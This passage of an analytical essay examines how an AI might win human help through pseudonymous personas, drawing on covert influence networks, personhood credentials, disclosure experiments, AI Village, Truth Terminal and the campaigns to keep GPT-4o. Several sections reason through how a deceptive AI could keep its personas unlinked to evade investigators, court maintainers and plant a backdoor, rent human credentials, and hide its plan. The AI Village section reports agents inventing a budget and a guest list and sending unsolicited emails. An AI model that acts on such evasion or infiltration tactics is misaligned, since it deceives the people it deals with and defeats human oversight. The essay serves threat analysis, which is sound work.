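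The Iranian personas also asked for help by tagging journalists and politicians in posts and inviting them to collaborate on content. Meta doesn't report whether anyone accepted. Accepted invitations would be better evidence of cooperation than the number of followers.

All the covert networks in Meta's report used generative AI in some form, and the size of their followings had little to do with how many accounts they ran.

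| Network | Accounts and pages removed from Facebook and Instagram | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli company working for several clients | 1,263 | 280,500 |
| Network run from France and Spain, probably for Russians | 38 | 189,600 |
| Iranians posing as Americans | 35 | 79,400 |
| Network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | 500 |
| Russian network with an invented think tank | 24 | 400 |

The totals count people twice if they followed a network on both sites, and some followers may have been fake. Many of the Israeli network's accounts existed only to comment on its main accounts, so that Facebook and Instagram would show the main accounts to more people. The Russian network invented an "International Burke Institute" and gave it AI-generated analysts who spoke to the camera in videos. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising but attracted almost nobody.

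A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them on X. Anthropic found little sign that real people paid attention, though it stopped the operation early.

Even a large audience may not change its mind. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which people ran by hand, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but their influence on public opinion remains in question. Most of these campaigns were meant to attract attention, so they are a poor test of how many people would do a job for a persona. They do show how weak the first term in the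 reach formula can be, since a campaign can publish 8,913 articles without reaching 8,913 readers.

Platforms remove many fake accounts. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts in 2025 for links to scam centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, including 200 that posted against AI data centres. Many of these accounts may have had no AI behind them, and nobody knows how many others the companies missed. An account can also serve its purpose before anyone removes it. A scammer needs a persona only until the victim pays, whereas the Jia Tan persona had to last 28 months.

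### When one persona exposes the rest

Investigators usually find fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The French agency's news sites appeared to be separate local newsrooms, but they shared hosting. On 11 September 2025 they also published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic could then connect about 70 sites to one operator.

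Human propagandists make these mistakes too, but copies of one model have more in common than human employees do. The copies tend to use the same phrases and arguments and to react the same way to a strange question. A trick that gets one copy to reveal its instructions will probably work on the others. If Cass, the agent that gave "George" its passwords, had run a thousand personas, it could have lost them all to the same story.

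An AI can hide some of the signs that one actor is running many personas. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI swarms to vary their slang, profile pictures and posting times enough to get past detectors built for simpler bots. In the Zurich test on Reddit, the forum's moderators learned about the AI accounts only after the test ended. Meta says that looking at behaviour still works against networks that use AI, but its evidence comes from the networks it caught.

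The damage from discovery depends on how closely the personas are connected. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of discovery in any month. An actor with 100 unconnected personas loses about one a month and can easily replace it. If the discovery of any one exposes the rest, the chance that the whole operation survives a month is

0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent,

and its chance of surviving a year is about six in a million. A single persona with the same monthly risk would have a 75 percent chance of lasting as long as Jia Tan did (0.99^28). For a long infiltration, a large connected network is therefore much worse than one good persona.

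The AI could keep its personas separate by giving each its own server, payment method and perhaps even its own model. The personas could still share information in private. But if they praised one another's work or joined in the same complaint, they would create a pattern that an investigator might find later, as happened with the accounts that supported Jia Tan. The AI would therefore have to choose between having its personas support one another in public and protecting the rest if one is exposed.

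Courting 300 maintainers has the same weakness. If one of them finds a backdoor and publishes it, the other 299 will look again at their own helpful newcomers. The AI could reduce this risk by waiting until it had won over several maintainers and then acting everywhere on the same day, but the longer it waits, the more likely someone is to notice.

### One name per person

Communities could also raise F by limiting each person to one name. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", which let people stay anonymous but prevent them from starting over under a new name. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies only one name per person in each community, without learning the name.

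They explain the method with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, makes sure this person has not applied before, and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant takes the letter out and can now show everyone a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. Software can do the same with a cryptographic technique called a blind signature.

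Such schemes are now called proof of personhood, and AI is a new reason to want them. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) examine them as a way to tell who is real online while protecting privacy. A later paper with the same main title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes several existing versions. Idena uses a test meant to tell humans from machines, BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on social connections and on people vouching for one another, and other schemes scan the iris.

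These checks would not all work equally well against an AI. An agent that can pass Idena's test once might pass it a thousand times. Vouching is harder to fake, but Gressel's volunteers trusted an AI after a week of messages, and some of them might have vouched for it. For an iris scan, an AI would need a person to be scanned on its behalf.

F would then be the price of renting a person's credential. At $25 each, the typical pay for an errand on RentAHuman, a thousand credentials would cost $25,000, roughly a hundred times the price of a thousand American phone verifications. The real price would probably be higher, since a lender whose persona was caught cheating could never get another name in that community. Each lender could also report the scheme. Still, Oleksandr Didenko managed up to 871 identities for overseas IT workers, so a market in borrowed identities already exists.

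A credential proves that a real person is using a name, but not that the person is honest. A rule of one name per person would have made it much harder to invent the users who complained to Collin. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who needed only one name and could have obtained a credential like anyone else. An AI with one borrowed credential and enough patience could follow the same plan.

The schemes would also exclude some honest people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks endanger privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. In Friedman and Resnick's model, once certified names are available, members cheat anyone who doesn't use one, because an honest person would have no reason to refuse. Satoshi Nakamoto could have used a certified name and stayed anonymous, but a dissident without identity documents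 could not get one. An AI agent could use one only if somebody lent it theirs.

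## When people know they are dealing with an AI

The volunteers who tested Bitcoin assumed that Satoshi Nakamoto was a person or a group of people, and Lasse Collin assumed the same of Jia Tan. An AI using a pseudonym can benefit from this assumption until someone discovers that it is an AI. If people help much less when they know they are dealing with an AI, the human cases overstate how much help an AI could win openly, and an AI that needed help would have a strong reason to hide what it is.

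Researchers have tested the effect of disclosure, or telling people that they are dealing with an AI, mostly in two ways. Some had people play games for money with a partner they knew was a machine. Others labeled an AI's messages as written by AI. Disclosure hurt the AI much more in the games than in the studies of labeled messages.

### Games for money

In the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game that members play in Friedman and Resnick's model, two players do well by cooperating, but each does better by cheating a partner who cooperates. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, had roughly 700 people play 50 rounds of the game with either another person or a bot. The researchers misled half of them about which it was, so that they could separate the effect of a partner's behaviour from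 the effect of what people believed the partner to be.

Bots that people took for humans won more cooperation than real humans did. This advantage disappeared when people believed they were playing a bot, and many rounds of cooperative play did not remove the bias. As el-Showk reports in *Human bias burdens bots* (2019), telling 190 participants that people do better if they treat a bot as they would a human also made no difference.

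One possible explanation is that people expect machines to cheat. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this on Americans in *Algorithm exploitation* and found an explanation less flattering to people. In their trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

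Among second players, 75 percent chose the fair split when a human had trusted them, but only 34 percent did when an AI had. Most took the extra money from the AI even though 83 percent had predicted that it would cooperate. People who exploited an AI reported little of the guilt that people felt about exploiting a human. In another game, where players would have lost points by cheating a cooperative partner, people cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a human.

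In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. Japanese second players returned an AI's trust much more often than Americans did. Japanese participants who had cheated a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. So how people treat machines seems to depend partly on custom, which could change in either direction as people spend more time with AI.

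Participants may also have reasoned that points are worthless to a machine. That reasoning did not apply in the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), where ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a real person, who received the money. The experiment had 2,905 participants.

| Experiment | Choice | Share with a human partner | Share with an AI partner |
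|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | Trusting first | 74% | 78% |
| | Returning the trust | 75% | 34% |
| | Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Trusting first | 68% | 79% |
| | Returning the trust | 66% | 56% |
| | Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Trusting first | 74% | 62% |
| | Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |

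The American gap in the prisoner's dilemma was 13 points, but only 7 when a real person stood to lose, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. But participants in the ChatGPT experiment were also less willing to trust first, unlike the Americans and the Japanese. The Japanese gap of 10 points in returning trust was not statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that a real difference of that size could have gone undetected.

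A client who pays in advance is in much the same position as the first player in the trust game. An AI that openly hires strangers would therefore need escrow or small instalments more than a human client would, because some workers who would feel bad about cheating a human would readily cheat an AI.

Dvorak and colleagues also included a condition in which people did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding. Participants treated this unknown partner as well as they treated a human, even though they expected others to be using ChatGPT. An AI behind a pseudonym may therefore not have to convince people that it is human, as long as they remain unsure.

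### The effect of a short conversation

People could not talk freely with the machine in any of these games, whereas Satoshi and Jia Tan got most of their help through conversation. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) added conversation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of its 234 participants played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the instructions described as an AI chatbot. Two cooperators received 30 points each, and two cheats received 17 each. If one player cheated a cooperator, the cheat received 37 and the cooperator received nothing. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another one.

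These numbers make steady cooperation the selfish choice against a partner who will never forgive a cheat. The expected totals are

30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points for cooperating throughout

37 + 0.8 × 17 / (1 − 0.8) = 105 points for cheating from the start.

Two players can still end up cheating each other if neither expects the other to cooperate. Without conversation, participants cooperated in 49 percent of rounds, although GPT-5.2 opened nearly every game by cooperating. A single chat before the first round raised participants' cooperation rate to 84 percent. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more.

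When participants could chat before every round, those paired with the AI cooperated about eight percentage points more often than those paired with a human, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three of the seven games. The most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move, while the most common strategy with the AI was to always cooperate. But the AI cheated so rarely that the two strategies usually led to the same moves.

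The comparison has some weaknesses. The games with AI chat took place in Lancaster, while the human pairs and the games without chat were in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect the location to have mattered. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI in each round but only 40 seconds with a human, because the AI was slower to respond. These differences probably can't explain a jump of 35 points, but they might explain eight points.

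The games without conversation therefore make disclosure look more harmful than it often would be. An AI that can talk and offers a deal that benefits both sides may lose little by disclosing that it is an AI. Hosting a laptop for a monthly fee looks like such a deal to the host. However, the participants in this experiment earned £14.89 on average and risked losing only a few points.

### Labels on messages

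Early studies of AI labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one experiment in which people liked vaccine messages less when they were labeled as coming from an AI, and another in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive with such a label. But a message can change people's minds even if they rate it poorly.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as coming from an expert AI or a human policy expert, or had no label. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference, even though most participants believed the one they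 saw. However, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

Some businesses have disclosed less than they could about their use of AI, as Andon Market did with its job applicants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent label based on the EU's design (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Their 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and a third also saw its actual instructions, including the one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

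| What participants saw | Average change in support, out of 100 points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

In every group, 98 to 99 percent of participants recognised that they were talking to a chatbot, so the AI label gave them almost no new information. The result therefore doesn't help much in judging what would happen if a trusted online friend turned out to be a machine. The earlier experiment is somewhat more useful, because many of its participants believed that a human had written the message. But they had read only a single text, and nobody had befriended them first.

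Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions, and so knew its purpose, argued back more in their own minds, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The conversation still had about half its usual effect.

A warning can make people harder for an AI to persuade even if it doesn't say what the AI will argue for. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants read a short general warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. In the second experiment, others also learned which side their chatbot would take. Overall, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 percent, and naming the side added no significant protection. People's general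 trust in AI did not fall significantly. A community that expected AI recruiters could easily give its members a similar warning, although nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

The results of the games and the labelling studies probably differ because participants judge different things. An argument for letting colleges pay athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so a reader who learns that an AI wrote it has little reason to ignore it. In the trust game, the second player decides whether the partner deserves any money, which depends a great deal on who the partner is.

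An AI that discloses what it is would probably have the least trouble getting help from people who want a product or a wage, and the most with people who are looking for a colleague. Satoshi's first readers could judge Bitcoin's design on its merits, and some of them might have tried the software even if an AI had signed the paper. The matplotlib maintainers, by contrast, wanted a newcomer who might stay with the project.

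The experiments also suggest that an AI with a harmful plan would often gain more by hiding the plan than by hiding that it is an AI. Collin was short of help and might have accepted good patches from a contributor he knew was an AI, but he would certainly not have knowingly accepted a backdoor. If an AI can disclose that it is an AI and still hide its plan, rules that require only that disclosure will do little to protect people like him.

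### The AI Village

Laboratory participants have to deal with whatever partner they get, but people on the internet can ignore an AI. They can ignore the agents in AI Village, a public project that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. The agents are built on models from several companies. Each has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. Anyone can watch them work.

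In the first project, four agents tried to raise money for charity. They worked about two hours a day for 30 days and set up a donation page and a Twitter account. According to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. A year later, much more capable agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) gives the organisers' explanation for the drop in donations. In 2025 most donations came from people following the agents' progress, and fewer people were excited to follow along the second time. Visitors could write in the group chat in 2025, where they encouraged the agents and helped them when they got stuck. By 2026 only agents could use it. Many people also had agents at work by then, so an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty.

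The agents also aimed most of their promotion at the wrong audience, other AIs. They had just spent a week on social networks for AI agents, and Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one blogging site for agents. On Twitter, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had gained hundreds of followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 had barely ten in 2026.

The agents also had less freedom to approach humans. In a 2026 post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro wrote that they could not contact people unprompted without the organisers' approval. They had submitted several requests and were waiting for answers. At that point they had 12 donors, who had given about $27 each.

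The organisers had reason to be careful. Around Christmas 2025 they had asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers. One thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, for his work. Pike was furious, according to It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, and other recipients complained. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that thank-you notes from AI systems "can't possibly feel meaningful". A thank-you note normally shows that somebody took the trouble to write it, and patches also stop showing that effort when they become easy to produce.

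So much changed between the two fundraisers that the fall from nearly $2,000 to $510 can't show that people have become less generous towards AI, let alone that newer models are worse fundraisers. The organisers' rule also kept the 2026 agents from contacting thousands of people. A fairer test would let them, but many people would find it very annoying.

The first fundraiser is still good evidence that strangers will give small sums at the request of an AI that is open about being one. The money went to established charities and the agents never handled it, so donors mainly had to trust the charities. Satoshi and the darknet sellers, by contrast, asked people to rely on the pseudonym itself.

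### Two parties

After the first fundraiser, the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to the celebration in Dolores Park, San Francisco. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* is unusually frank about who did what.

The agents wrote the story, made the slides and a sign-up form, and advertised the event. They had much more trouble finding a venue. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues. OpenAI's o3 invented a budget, and the one venue they negotiated with wanted $7,500. On day 20 the organisers told them to give up and choose a park. Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days looking for it while humans in the chat kept telling them it had never existed.

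People did many of the things the agents could not. A visitor to the chat offered to telephone a library for them and pointed out that they could book online. Others coached them through captchas, and the organisers provided someone to film the event. When the agents needed a host, Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also asked on Twitter, where Larissa Schiavo volunteered before either of them accepted. She read the story aloud while the audience voted on what should happen next.

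Three people who knew they were dealing with an AI were therefore willing to host its party for free. They were already interested enough to sign up or to follow the agents, so they resemble the early Bitcoin volunteers more than random strangers. They were also unusually forgiving, since a human organiser who made up a budget and a guest list would have lost most of his helpers.

In June 2026 newer agents organised another event in San Francisco. This time the organisers assigned Schiavo to help from the start. She signed the rental agreement for the venue, did the shopping and tested the equipment. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026). The agents were much better at planning by then and caught mistakes such as a wrong street address, but they still needed a human to sign the agreement and do the shopping.

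### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, an AI that posts mostly jokes and strange prophecies on X, received much more money than the agents in the village. Andy Ayrey, a researcher, built it from a freely available Llama model and trained it on his conversations with a version of Claude. In the summer of 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after talking with it on X. That October, cryptocurrency traders created a token called Goatseus Maximus in response to its posts. The price rose quickly, and the tokens allocated to Truth Terminal were soon worth more than a million dollars.

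In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew calls Ayrey the "human operator" of Truth Terminal, and Ayrey's own description suggests that he did much of the work. The model produced several possible continuations, and he selected the promising ones and asked it to continue from there, so the public saw only what he had chosen. Nobody knows how well the bot would have done if it had posted its first drafts, and Ayrey was unsure whether the agent was the model, the bot or the ideas it spread.

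Other people made most of the remaining decisions. Traders created and promoted the token, and many buyers presumably hoped to sell it at a higher price. Buyers with that motive were not doing the AI a favour, even if it got richer. Q's followers also built something much larger from Q's posts, but they mostly believed what they read, whereas a trader could make money from Truth Terminal while thinking it was nonsense.

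Andreessen's gift is better evidence of cooperation, because he knew the recipient was an AI and had no right to get the money back. But it is one gift from a very rich man who enjoys technology. Ayrey's own help is perhaps more interesting. He had built the model and knew exactly how it worked, yet he said it had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

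Truth Terminal has no legal standing, so whoever holds the keys to its cryptocurrency wallet controls the money. The newspapers' phrase "AI millionaire" is therefore misleading. If Ayrey and his associates spent the money against the model's stated wishes, Truth Terminal could complain to its followers only if Ayrey allowed it.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for more than a year, helped it out of affection. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

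In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. It reported that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which probably meant hundreds of thousands of people, given ChatGPT's size. Users organised petitions and posted under the slogan "keep4o", but this time the company retired the model anyway.

GPT-4o contributed to this by talking with people, often for months, in a warm and flattering style that came from OpenAI's training. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn one update because it made the model too agreeable. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned or directed a campaign. Its users decided to write the petitions and find one another. They were also defending something they used and enjoyed, as customers do when a company discontinues a favourite product.

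Some of GPT-4o's users clearly felt more than that. They described their grief in public, where strangers mocked them for it. Satoshi had admirers, and Q had believers who gave up their families, but neither talked privately every evening with each of hundreds of thousands of people. An AI can do this without pretending to be human, as GPT-4o did with users who knew it was an AI. The volunteers who spent a week chatting with a hidden AI had also grown fond of it, and the GPT-4o campaigns suggest that such fondness doesn't depend on deception.

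The campaigners gave time and subscription fees, and put up with some embarrassment. None of them had to break the law or work against their own interests, and nobody knows how many would have done so at the model's request. But the campaigns bear on the old reply that people could always switch a dangerous AI off. In August 2025 a company switched a model off, and enough customers objected, unprompted by the model, that the company switched it back on.
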